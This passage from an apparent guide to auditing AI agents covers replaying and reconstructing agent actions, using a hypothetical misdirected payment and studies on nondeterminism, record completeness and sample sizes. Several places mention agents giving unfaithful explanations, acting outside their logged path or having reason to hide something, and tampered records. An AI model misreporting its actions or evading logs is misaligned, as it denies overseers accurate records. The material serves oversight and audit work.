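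A live rerun tests whether the company is still exposed to the fault. If someone has fixed the vendor record since March, a correct payment could be due to the fix or to the agent. The company must replace the payment tool with a stand-in that sends no money, or the rerun could pay the fraudster again.

The outcome of a replay can depend on where each tool result comes from. *DNative-Twin* compares recorded responses, a read-only copy of the tool, and a stand-in that returns a result chosen in advance. All three led to the same outcome as long as the data stayed the same. In tests that changed a budget or a supplier's status, the recorded responses still reflected the old data, while the read-only copy showed the change. The stand-in reproduced the effect of the change without touching the live system. A report on a replay should therefore state the source of each tool result.

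| Operation | What stays the same | What it can show about the payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the rule check | The request, the rules and the approval | Whether the gateway followed its rules, and whether a new rule would have stopped the payment | Why the agent chose the account |
| Frozen replay | Everything the agent read | How often the agent pays account 9920 on the same material | What the agent would do with today's data |
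| Live rerun | The task and the instructions | Whether the company is still exposed | Whether a different result comes from the agent or from changed data |

### Why the same input can produce a different output

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. Investigators are losing the ability to change this setting. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026. That version returns an error if a request includes them. Google deprecated the same three settings in July.

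A temperature of zero would not guarantee a repeat anyway. Developers can also fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed does not control the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Such differences usually have no visible effect, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice.

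Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, attributes the varying order mainly to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the processor splits up each sum. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see, so the same request may get a different answer in the afternoon than at night. A common explanation had been that the many parts of a graphics processor finish their work in an unpredictable order, but when the lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times, the results were identical.

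An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, so servers also save time by reusing their calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests whether this changes the output. The researchers ran 80 tool-using tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed, sending one request at a time to rule out the effect of batches. Repeated runs matched in every token when reuse was turned off. Turning it on changed how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, behaved in 37.4% of tasks. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each, as many people do to run models on their own computers.

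Each version of the calculation was repeatable once the researchers restored the server's saved work. But this work is not part of the request, so a company could store the model's exact input and settings and still be unable to repeat the output. The study used one type of consumer graphics card and no commercial hosted models, so its percentages may not apply to those models.

Engineers can remove the effect of batches by making the processor add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, the server's total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measures losses of up to 74% and proposes a faster method based on how the server schedules requests. *LLM-42* suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly use repeatable processing for debugging and verification.

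A company that runs an open model on its own machines could accept the drawbacks of repeatable processing for an investigation. Its replays would then match one another, but they might not match the original run, which took place on a busy server with different rounding. To reproduce the original output exactly, the company would have needed to use repeatable processing during the original run in March.

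### Models that the provider has retired or replaced

Providers also withdraw models, sometimes before a dispute begins. As of late 2026, their terms differ on how much notice customers get and what happens to requests for a withdrawn model.

| Provider | Minimum notice | What happens to a request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | It fails |
| OpenAI | Six months for general models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | It fails, though some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access |
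| Google | Varies | It may fail, or go to a newer model |

Suppose the paying company's agent used Claude Opus 4 in March 2026 and the supplier complained at the end of June. Anthropic announced on 14 April that it would retire the model and did so on 15 June, so the investigator would be two weeks too late to get it from Anthropic. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them available again one day, but an investigator can't rely on that. Other companies' cloud platforms set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so she should check whether one of them still offers Opus 4.

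OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice. It allows for faster retirement over safety or legal concerns, and lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with only three months' notice. OpenAI also set 30 November as the end date for reusable prompts that customers stored on its servers. If a company's log recorded only a prompt's identifier, the agent's instructions may be lost after that date.

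Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it eight weeks later, and now automatically sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An investigator who replayed an action under the recorded model name would get no error message and might not realize that a different model had answered.

If a replay might matter, the company should run it as soon as a dispute begins. It should also check its open disputes whenever a provider announces that it will retire a model. Retirement isn't a problem if the agent originally used an open model that the company stores itself.

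### How often agents repeat themselves

Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* measures how consistently agents behave when simulated financial tasks are rerun. In one set of 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether to repair a faulty data record automatically, quarantine it or pass it to a person. The agent ran three times on each case. It made the same decision all three times in 42 cases (84%), but called the same tools in the same order all three times in 13 (26%).

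*Unanimity* is the share of cases in which every run gave the same result. In one unanimous case, the agent chose to quarantine a trade with a negative price in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a person in only one of them. That difference would matter to someone relying on the alert.

An agent can also repeat its sequence of tools more often than its decision. In a set of cases about suspicious transactions, the open model GPT-OSS 20B repeated the sequence in 92% of cases and the decision in 86%, so measuring one does not replace measuring the other.

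Some of the agreement on decisions may also come from the testing software, because it filled in a default when it could not find a valid decision in the model's reply. For the faulty records, that default was "quarantine". The logs don't show when this happened, so the 84% may overstate how consistently the model decided.

Unanimity also depends on how many times the agent runs. Suppose an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another answer 10% of the time. The chance that all k runs agree is

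0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

which is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight. The agent is equally consistent in both tests, but eight runs give it more chances to differ. Khatchadourian ran hosted models three times and local ones eight times, so their unanimity scores are not directly comparable.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a later study by the same author, measures *agreement* instead, which is the share of a case's runs that gave the most common result, averaged across cases. A case in which two of three runs agree scores 67%, but would count as zero towards unanimity. On 23 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each ran 100 simulated cases three times. The results cover the 570 of 600 runs from cases with three valid records.

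| What matched | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| The tools and their order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| The tools, their arguments and their results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

Three completely different runs still score 33% on this measure, so the figures in the last row are closer to the minimum than they appear. The decisions look more consistent than the 84% for Claude Sonnet 4, but partly because this measure is more lenient. With 94.2% agreement over three runs, all three runs could agree in as few as 83% of cases.

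Some of the variation in the last row is harmless. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. It worded its explanation to a person differently each time, which was enough to make all three paths count as different. But it also searched the history of earlier repairs with different terms. One search found nothing, and the other two found an entry covering 50 similar cases. A frozen replay of the run that found nothing would have had no recorded response to the search terms used in the other two runs.

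Agents can be far more consistent when they have less freedom. In a separate test, two small models running locally had to use the same four tools in every case. Over eight runs, they repeated every decision, argument and result exactly in 99 of 100 cases, and the remaining case was excluded because of formatting errors. The paying company would probably get more repeatable behaviour from an agent that follows a fixed procedure for checking invoices than from one that chooses its own steps.

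An agent can be consistently wrong. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, a small model gave the same answer in all three runs although an explicit rule required a different one. Records can also agree perfectly and still be incomplete, if the same calls are missing from all of them.

One correct rerun of the $48,000 payment is therefore weak evidence. If the agent pays the wrong account in 10% of runs on the March input, five reruns would all pay the right account 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and the investigator would need 29 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Seeing it would show that the recovered input can produce the error, but wouldn't prove that it happened the same way in March.

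### Deciding whether a difference matters

When a replay differs from the original, the investigator must decide whether the difference matters. *DNative-Twin* sorts differences into four groups. A benign difference leaves the evidence, rules and authority behind the decision intact, and a material one changes them. A critical difference breaks a mandatory requirement, such as a required review. An unresolved difference is one where the evidence is not good enough to classify it.

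The researchers tested this sorting on 300 examples, which they made by applying ten kinds of change to 30 records from a public log of travel permits. By design, 180 changes were benign, 30 were material and 90 were unresolved. They measured *recall*, the share of the 90 unresolved examples that the software labelled unresolved.

| Information available to the software | Unresolved examples found | Recall |
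|---|---|---|
| The recorded steps and the links between them | 0 of 90 | 0 |
| The same, with the replay conditions, including the state of each tool | 60 of 90 | 0.667 |
| The same, with the results of verification checks | 90 of 90 | 1.0 |

With only the recorded steps, the software labelled all 90 as benign, which is the most dangerous mistake it could make. Suppose the agent's call to an account-checking service timed out in March but succeeded in the replay. If the log records the call but not the timeout, the two runs look the same, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the service had confirmed the account in March.

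The researchers supplied the verification results themselves, so the perfect score shows how much such results would help, but not whether a company could obtain them. The experiment also included no critical examples, because the only change that could have produced one required a request above 50,000, and none of the 30 records had a request that large.

### Whether the agent's own reasons can be trusted

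A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that the recovered context does not explain why the agent acted as it did. The company wants to know why the agent relied on the note over the vendor record. The saved input contains both, but it does not show how the model chose between them.

The agent's written reasoning may not fill this gap, because Ren and colleagues cite studies finding that a model's explanation can misstate why it acted and which inputs mattered. They compare such explanations to management representations, the statements a company's managers make about their own work. Auditors collect these but look for better evidence elsewhere. Even a false explanation may be important evidence, for example of an attempt to deceive a manager.

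The cause may also lie outside the context. Ren and colleagues describe a study in which a model read records of company earnings calls from 2019 and named COVID-19 as a risk. Nobody on those calls could have known about the pandemic, so the model must have learned about it in training. Telling the model to ignore later events did not help. A complete copy of the input would let an investigator rule out the earnings calls as the source of this answer, but it would not contain the cause.

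Neither the context nor the agent's explanation is enough to establish why the agent acted. The investigator can still find out which inputs made a difference, without asking the agent.

### Changing one input and running the agent again

Suppose the investigator replays the last request before the payment 20 times, and the model chooses account 9920 in 17 runs. She then changes only the number in the note, to a made-up one ending 5063, and repeats the test. If the model now chooses 5063 in 16 runs and never chooses 9920, she has strong evidence that it takes the account number from the note.

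Replacing the number is a better test than deleting the note. Deletion also shortens the input and removes whatever else the note contained, so she couldn't be sure which change mattered. The same problem arises in *DFAH-Bench*, which tests an AI judge that decides whether a banking agent may approve a customer's referral after the offer has expired. The judge wrongly allowed the referral in 18 of 20 requests when it could read the agent's written rationale, and in one of 20 when it couldn't. The rationale may have persuaded the judge, but removing it also shortened the input and took away information, so Khatchadourian does not claim that persuasion was the cause. The test covered only one selected case, and a different judge blocked every expired referral.

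The result is still a reason to be cautious about explanations. Reading the agent's account first may also make it easier for an investigator to accept what the agent did, so she should examine the other records before reading it.

Such tests can separate material that reached the model from material that changed its behaviour. Ren and colleagues describe a system that fed invented financial news to trading agents. Of the fake items, 69% reached the agent's decision, but only 26.7% changed the trade. The first figure could come from a log of inputs, but the second requires comparing the agent's trades with and without the fake news.

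A test can also miss a real cause. If the invoice and the note had both contained 9920, changing the note alone might have made no difference, because the model could have taken the number from the invoice. The investigator would need to change each separately and then both together.

Small changes near a limit need particular attention. *DNative-Twin* made 42 changes that should have affected a decision and detected 36. It missed the other six because each raised an amount from 50,000 to 50,001, just over the limit for a stricter rule, and the detector was set to react only at 55,000. If a company requires approval above $10,000, testing with $10,001 would reveal more than testing with $48,000.

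### Finding where a failure began

Even a complete log may not make it obvious which step caused a failure. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests this with logs of tasks that teams of AI agents failed. Human experts had marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where it made the decisive error. Ren and colleagues report that the best method found the right agent in 53.5% of cases, but the right step in only 14.2%.

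The step is harder to find than the agent, partly because there are more steps than agents and partly because the answer can depend on judgement. In the invoice case, the agent saved a wrong account number in February, the model used it in March, and the gateway accepted an approval for a different account. Correcting any of these errors would have prevented the loss. An engineer who maintains the gateway and one who maintains the memory store could read the same log and reasonably name different steps.

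*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier ways of finding the responsible agent by asking the agents that took part in a failed task to find the fault themselves. Each agent reviews its own work and what it saw of the others, then votes privately on which part of the system failed. The paper compares this with a single model that reads the whole log, using three models on 121 cases from Who&When and on two simulated systems, one for medical rehabilitation and one for trading. The private votes did better in all nine combinations of model and test setting, by up to 50 percentage points.

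Letting the agents read one another's reviews before voting made the results worse, because they tended to agree on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other did not make up for the loss. When several people or AI systems read the same log, a company should therefore have each one write down a conclusion before they discuss it.

The private votes identify a faulty part of the system but not the step at which it failed, so they don't address the 14.2%. They also depend on the agents' own accounts, which is risky if an agent has a reason to hide something. An investigator could use the votes to decide where to look, but should base her findings on the records.

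### What the company could conclude about the payment

With the March note and the replays above, the company could defend a much stronger finding, that the note was very probably the source of the error. Account 9920 appeared nowhere else in the model's input. The model usually paid that account when given the same input again, and it paid a different account when the number in the note changed. The company could prevent a repeat by making the payment software take account numbers only from the vendor database.

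This finding does not show that the model compared the two numbers and judged the note more reliable. The repair is the same whether or not it did, but the difference would matter if someone accused the agent of knowingly evading the approval rule. The context could show that the rule and the approved account were both in the model's input, but not that the agent meant to break the rule.

Answering a question about what an agent did may take much less work than rerunning the agent. To settle the employee's complaint about her leave, the manager only has to compare the assistant's reply with the policy it retrieved.

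The context of the March payment doesn't show how the wrong number got into the note, because the agent wrote the number down during an earlier task. To find out, the investigator would have to recover what the agent was reading at that time, and the company may not have thought that task worth protecting.

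## Measuring the reconstruction success rate

The investigator of the $48,000 payment at first recovered eleven of the twelve required fields, but the reconstruction failed because the note was missing. The company cannot judge from one failure how it would fare with the next complaint. For that it needs its *reconstruction success rate*, the share of all protected actions for which someone can recover and verify every required field within a set time.

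No standard specifies how to calculate this rate. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents did, lists trace completeness among measures that researchers have proposed but not yet agreed on how to define. Each company therefore has to write its own definition, and the same records can produce a much higher or lower rate depending on the wording.

### Four choices in the definition

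The rate's *denominator* should include every protected action the agent took in the period, even those missing from the agent's own record. A batch of 50 payments counts as 50 actions, since any of them can lead to a dispute. Three attempts at one payment count as one action, but the reconstruction should recover all three. Actions that the gateway blocked need their own rate because they never reach the bank. The design in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) keeps evidence that a blocked action did not run, so that a blocked payment does not look like a missing log entry.

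The *required fields* come from the company's list for that type of action, and the company must finalize the list before anyone sees the results. An action counts as a success only if every field on the list is present. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) applies the same all-or-nothing rule to robots. A decision counts as reconstructable only if the log contains the action, the alternatives and the reason for the choice.

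*Verification* means checking that a recovered field is correct, and careful reading is a poor way to do it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed one item in each of 115 records from programming agents, for example by making a failed test look like a pass. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, identified 37%. The changes were deliberately hard to spot, so clumsier ones might be easier to find.

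Checking against a separate record worked far better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model. When they compared another set of records with this ledger, they found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A company could keep a similar ledger by routing requests to the model through a server that another team runs. A matching hash is weaker evidence if only the harness has a copy of the input, so the company should state for each field whether it checked against a separate record or only against the harness's copy.

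The *time limit* runs from the request for a reconstruction to its completion. Without a limit, the company could count a payment's context as recoverable because someone might eventually find the right backup. Five working days might suit a supplier's complaint, while a suspected theft could require an answer within hours.

### Coverage and fidelity

Nian and colleagues' *Auditable Agents* gives formulas for two related measures. Let S be the set of policy-relevant actions, and let C be those for which the record preserves at least one field. For an action s, let F(s) be the fields someone needs to reconstruct its effect, and R(s) the fields they can recover from the record. The *action coverage rate* is

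ACR = |C| / |S|

and *record fidelity*, summed over every action s in C, is

RF = (1 / |C|) × Σ |F(s) ∩ R(s)| / |F(s)|

Coverage and fidelity detect different faults. A log that holds only the time of each payment has full coverage but very low fidelity, while one that holds every field for one payment in a thousand, and nothing about the rest, has full fidelity but almost no coverage. By convention, both measures equal 1 when there were no relevant actions, so a company that had none in a month should report "no protected actions" instead of 100%.

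Nian and colleagues also set thresholds for five other measures.

| Measure | What it describes | What a poor result could mean for a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle phase coverage | The share of a task's phases that the record identifies | The log shows the successful attempt but not the blocked one before it |
| Gap burden | How much activity the missing phases contain, in steps or in time | One missing phase contains 1,000 steps |
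| Structural policy decidability rate | The share of machine-checkable rules that the record can settle | Nobody can check the rules that depend on approval |
| Attribution completeness | The share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The log names the agent that paid but not the one that gave it the task |
| Integrity strength | The level of protection against tampering, from 0 to 3 | Someone could alter the log without detection |

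Under their definition, a task is auditable only if it meets all seven thresholds, so a strong result on one measure cannot make up for a weak result on another. But because record fidelity is an average over fields, a task can meet a high fidelity threshold while many of its actions lack an essential field.

### Why an average over fields misleads

Suppose the company keeps each of the twelve payment fields for 99% of payments, and the losses are independent of one another. The average looks excellent, but the chance that a payment has all twelve fields is

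0.99¹² = 0.886

so only 88.6% of payments are complete. Roughly 114 of every 1,000 lack at least one field. An answer with five required fields would do better, at 95.1%, simply because it has fewer fields to lose.

Losses are rarely independent. If the 1% losses always hit the same payments, 99% of payments would be complete, but if no payment lost more than one field, only 88% would be. The average over fields is 99% in both cases, so the company has to count complete actions directly.

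If fields are lost independently, the company must keep each of the twelve fields about 99.92% of the time for 99% of payments to have complete records.

### One month of payments

Suppose the bank's ledger shows that the agent made 1,000 payments in a month. The agent's record includes 980 of them. For 940 of those, the company recovered and verified all twelve fields in time. If each of the other 40 recorded payments lacks exactly one field, the same records produce four different percentages.

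| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record fidelity | (940 + 40 × 11/12) / 980 | 99.7% |
| Action coverage rate | 980 / 1,000 | 98.0% |
| Complete records, as a share of recorded payments | 940 / 980 | 95.9% |
| Reconstruction success rate | 940 / 1,000 | 94.0% |

The company's rate is 94.0%. The 95.9% figure leaves out the 20 payments missing from the agent's record. Those 20 may deserve the most attention, because the agent may have made them by a route that bypasses the gateway and its approval rules.

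### Why the count must come from the receiver

The agent's record cannot supply the denominator of the success rate, because valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain don't show that the record is complete. Zhao proves that two agents can leave identical logs even if one of them also took an unapproved action and didn't log it.

A record can be incomplete even when the agent is honest. Dai and colleagues found that one widely used programming harness, unmodified, left some of the model's tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs.

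The company should therefore match each payment on the bank's list to an entry in the agent's record. Any payment without an entry is a gap in coverage. The company should also look for entries with no matching payment, which may mean that the bank refused the request or that the entry is false. Comparing totals is not enough, because ten missing entries and ten false ones would cancel out.

The bank's list must also show which payments the agent made. In one of Zhao's examples, a signed log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own credentials would remove much of this uncertainty. Until the company can explain an unmatched payment, it should keep the payment in the denominator and count it as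 a failure.

Even a receiver's records can reach the company incomplete. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the systems that carry out an agent's actions issue signed receipts. It points out that a log operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. It suggests downloading the whole log or sending receipts to several independent logs. For a bank account, the company can also check that the opening balance and the listed transactions add up to the closing balance.

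An AI system that only answers questions leaves no bank records to count. The company could instead count its replies in the chat application that delivered them, if that application keeps its own log.

### A test that deleted calls from the record

Running the same task several times and comparing the results can fail to detect incomplete records, and Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench* shows why. Two small models each ran eight invented accounting cases three times, for 48 executions in total. In four cases the model had to fetch figures with three tools, and in the other four the prompt already contained them.

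All three runs of each case produced the same decision and the same tool calls. Khatchadourian then deleted either the first call or every call from copies of the records and applied three checks. One compared the repeated runs with one another, another looked for the names of the tools the case required, and the last compared each record with a list kept by the dispatcher, the part of the software that runs the tools.

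| Version of the record | Agreement between repeated runs | Records flagged for a missing expected tool | Records flagged by comparison with the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Perfect | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| First call deleted | Perfect | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| All calls deleted | Perfect | 24 of 48 | 48 of 48 |

Agreement stayed perfect because every run had lost the same calls. The check for expected tools missed the 24 executions in which the calls were optional. This would be a serious weakness for an agent that chooses its own steps, because nobody can list in advance every tool it should use.

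The dispatcher's list exposed every deletion, but the same running program produced both the list and the record. A crash could remove an entry from both, and neither would show an action that bypassed the dispatcher. A bank's ledger doesn't have this weakness, but it can confirm only the payment, not the searches that led to it.

### Estimating the total when no receiver has a full count

Some actions have no complete list. For example, several agents might edit files on a shared drive, where each log loses some entries and the drive shows only the edits that nobody later overwrote. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) adapts a method biologists use to count animals and estimates the total from the overlap between incomplete lists.

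Suppose the agents' logs contain 900 edits and the drive shows 800, with 720 appearing in both. The logs contain 720 of the 800 edits visible on the drive, or 90%. If they also contain 90% of the edits the drive no longer shows, there were 1,000 edits in all. The logs and the drive together account for 980, so about 20 are missing from both. Multiplying the 180 edits found only in the logs by the 80 found only on the drive, then dividing by 720, also gives 20.

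Theodoro tested the method on a system whose logging software crashed and restarted during each run. The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of the 277 runs analysed. Without the record of the system's final state, it did so in only 10, because the other two logs had lost entries in the same crashes and their overlap gave little information about the actions missing from both.

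The method can also fail without warning. In a simulation, Theodoro made the logs 20% more likely to lose actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number in only 18.7% of trials, yet it was barely wider than before. The estimate cannot reveal this problem, so Theodoro lists six conditions to check in the design of the system:

- No trusted counter already numbers every action. If one does, the company should use it.
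- Staff can match entries in different logs exactly, through identifiers that the model cannot change.
- At least two logs list every action separately, whatever route it takes, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
- One of the records is of a different kind, such as the final state of the drive.
- Actions that the logs lose together are as visible in that record as the rest.
- The interval allows for losses that come in blocks.

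For payments, using the bank's ledger is simpler and more reliable than estimating. Where no such ledger exists, an estimate is better than assuming the agent's log is complete.

### Drawing and scoring a sample

Software can check every payment for missing fields and mismatched hashes. The company also needs to have people reconstruct a random sample, because those checks don't show whether a person could find the records, link them correctly and finish in time.

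1. **Fix the rules.** The company writes down the period, the list of protected actions, the required fields, the time limit and the sample size before anyone looks at the records.
2. **Draw the sample.** Someone outside the agent team takes the full list of payments from the bank and picks from it at random. The agent team should not know in advance which payments will come up.
3. **Reconstruct each action.** A person who neither built nor operates the agent starts from the bank's reference, with the access a real investigator would have. She may read the agent's explanation but cannot use it to fill a required field.
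4. **Score each field.** She marks it as recovered and verified, recovered but unverified, or missing. The action succeeds only if every required field is in the top category before the deadline.
5. **Keep the failures.** A payment that is missing from the agent's record stays in the sample and counts as a failure. Nobody replaces it with an easier one.
6. **Check the scoring.** Another person scores some of the same actions without seeing the earlier scores, and the two resolve any differences.

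Ren and colleagues propose a related test for trading agents, in which auditors sample decisions, replay them and report how often the replay matches the original decision. The company should report this rate separately from the reconstruction success rate, because a replay can fail to match even when the record is complete.

### How many actions to check

If every reconstruction in the sample succeeds, the true failure rate may still be above zero. Suppose the failure rate is p. The chance that n random actions include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the company needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

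n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Actions to check, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If each reconstruction takes two hours, one person needs about three working weeks to do 59 and about three years to do 2,995. A company with only 1,000 payments a month cannot draw 2,995 from one month, so it would have to combine several months or check every payment.

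A small sample can show no failures even when the true failure rate is substantial. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran agents repeatedly on office tasks to see how often they caused damage. For tasks with no damage in eight runs, the 95% interval for the true rate extended to 36.9%. On another task, agents caused damage in 4 of 32 runs, or 12.5%. At that rate, eight runs would have a 34% chance of showing no damage.

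When some reconstructions fail, the company should give an interval with the rate. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which remains reasonable for small samples and for rates near 100%. If p̂ is the observed success rate in n actions, its ends are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the company reconstructs 282 of 300 sampled payments, the observed rate is 94.0% and the interval runs from 90.7% to 96.2%. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), people accepted 38 of 46 reconstructions of the files that programming agents had worked on. The rate is 82.6%, but with so few cases the interval extends from 69.3% to 90.9%.

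The formula assumes that the sampled actions are independent. If a storage fault wipes out an hour of records, reconstruction fails for every payment in that hour, so 300 payments sampled from three days give less information about the success rate than 300 sampled from the whole month. Theodoro's 277 test runs reused the same recorded sessions, and by one estimate, which Theodoro considers imprecise, they were equivalent to only about a third as many independent runs.

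Some cases may remain unresolved for reasons outside the company's control, such as a bank not replying. The company can then calculate the rate twice, counting those cases once as failures and once as successes. With 282 successes, 12 failures and 6 unresolved cases, the observed rate lies between 94.0% and 96.0%. If the company's own staff are too slow to meet the deadline, the case counts as a failure.

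### Separate rates for retries, handoffs and old records

If 2% of the company's payments involve a crash, a retry or a handoff between agents, a random sample of 300 will include only about six of them. The company should therefore sample these troubled payments separately. Suppose it checks 300 ordinary payments and recovers 298, then checks 100 troubled ones and recovers 50. Simply adding the samples together gives 348 of 400, or 87%, which is too low because troubled payments make up a quarter of the sample but only 2% of all payments. Weighting each rate by its real share gives

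0.98 × 99.3% + 0.02 × 50% = 98.3%

Both rates belong in the report, alongside the overall figure.

Handoffs need particular attention. In invented cases from *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026), average completeness was 85.0% for single agents, 67.5% for groups of agents using the same software, and 53.6% for groups whose agents used different software.

A success rate measured on recent actions is also a poor guide to the rate for old ones. On 1 April, someone could still have recovered the note behind the $48,000 payment, but the agent overwrote it on 2 April. The company should test payments at the age when complaints usually arrive, and again near the end of its promised retention period. Repeating the test on the same payments at one, six and twelve months would show when the evidence disappears, and often which system deleted it.

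### Planted actions with a known answer

The company usually cannot tell whether a complete-looking reconstruction of a real payment is true, but it can check its reconstructions of test payments. Someone outside the agent team gives the agent an invoice from a test supplier and keeps a separate copy of everything the model receives and every system's response. An investigator who does not know which payments are tests later reconstructs what happened, and the company compares her account with the copy.

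The company can also deliberately damage copies of the test records. Zhao proposes planting known breaches of a policy, then deleting fields, whole entries or the independent record, and re-signing a shortened log. If the missing evidence leaves the question open, the investigator should report that she cannot decide. The company should count wrong answers separately, because a confident wrong answer is worse than admitting that the evidence is insufficient.

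Dai and colleagues' method helps prevent tests from being too easy. Before using their altered records, they showed each original and its altered copy to a strong language model, and repaired the alterations until the model could not pick out the altered copies more often than chance. They also included unaltered records, because otherwise an investigator who suspected every record would have scored perfectly.

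Ren and colleagues suggest testing how well reviewers trace errors through an agent's memory by planting a false input and asking the reviewers to find every later decision it affected. For example, a company could plant a wrong account number in a test supplier's note and see whether reviewers find all the payments that relied on it. The company should also count the unaffected decisions they wrongly include.

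Test payments may be simpler than real ones, and the software may handle a test supplier differently, so results from test payments should stay out of the main rate. They are most useful for checking whether the reconstruction method works at all.

### Setting a threshold

No research establishes a success rate that is good enough for every company. Nian and colleagues leave all seven of their thresholds to each organisation and acknowledge offering no evidence on how to choose them. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* uses a synthetic example to demonstrate a release check that blocks a record scoring 0.542 and passes one scoring 0.667, on a scale based on twelve fields. A payment record that kept eight of the twelve required fields would also score 0.667, even if the approval was one of the missing fields.

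A company can start by deciding how many unexplained disputes it could tolerate. If 50 payments a year lead to disputes and the reconstruction success rate is 94%, it should expect to fail to reconstruct three of them. If disputes arise mainly from retries and handoffs, and the rate for disputed payments is only 75%, it should expect to fail on 12 or 13. It can then compare the likely cost of those failures with the cost of better records.

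Actions with more serious consequences need higher thresholds. The company may accept 95% for small refunds but require 99.9% for sending medical files. It could demonstrate 99.9% only with a large sample or by checking every case. Coverage needs the strictest standard, because a payment that is on the bank's list but missing from the agent's record may indicate unauthorised access. Every such payment needs an explanation, however good the overall rate is.

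The threshold should apply to the lower end of the interval, not to the observed rate. With 282 successes out of 300, the observed rate is 94.0% and the interval starts at 90.7%, so the company could say that it had met a 90% threshold but not a 93% one.

The company also has to choose the sample size beforehand. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, it has to reconstruct all of 59 sampled actions, or at least 92 of 93 if it allows for one failure. If it plans for 59, finds a failure and keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough, it can no longer claim 95% confidence.

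### How a company could inflate the rate

The easiest way to raise the rate without reconstructing more actions is to change what counts. A team could remove difficult actions from the protected list, move a field that is often missing from "required" to "useful", or add thousands of simple actions. If the company recovers 940 of 1,000 payments, then marks 9,000 easily recorded refunds as protected and recovers them all, its overall rate rises from 94.0% to 99.4%, although it can't explain any more payments than before. Reporting a separate rate for each type of action prevents this, as does reporting the rate under both the old and new definitions whenever the list changes.

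Exclusions have a similar effect and can be harder to judge, because some are reasonable. Leaving out three cases affected by limitations with binary files raises *Trace2Eval*'s success rate from 82.6% to 88.4%. Theodoro planned 300 runs of the main test and excluded 23 for technical faults, many of which occurred when the laptop running the test was asleep or low on battery. The method succeeded in 269 of the remaining 277 runs, and the interval lay above the 90% threshold. If the 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, or 89.7%, and no longer clearly meets the threshold. Theodoro reports both figures, and adds that the method succeeded in 19 of the 20 excluded runs that left a full record, so readers can judge the exclusions.

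A high success rate may also cover only the cases that reached the test. Khatchadourian measured how often an AI judge gave a valid decision on a banking agent's proposed actions. Of the 656 answers the judge returned, 644 (98.2%) were valid decisions. But the software had withheld many proposals from the judge because their context was too long, and the valid decisions covered only 70.3% of the 916 eligible actions. A company would similarly overstate its reconstruction success rate if it left out payments whose records were too large for its reconstruction software.

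People can distort the test without changing any definition. The agent team might learn which payments are in the sample and repair their records, or help the investigator find files she would not have found in a real dispute. The company might test only last week's payments, before any records expire. It might also let an investigator mark a field as "not applicable" when the record is blank.

A company that publishes the counts and conditions behind its rate makes these methods easier to spot. For the payments in the example, it could report:

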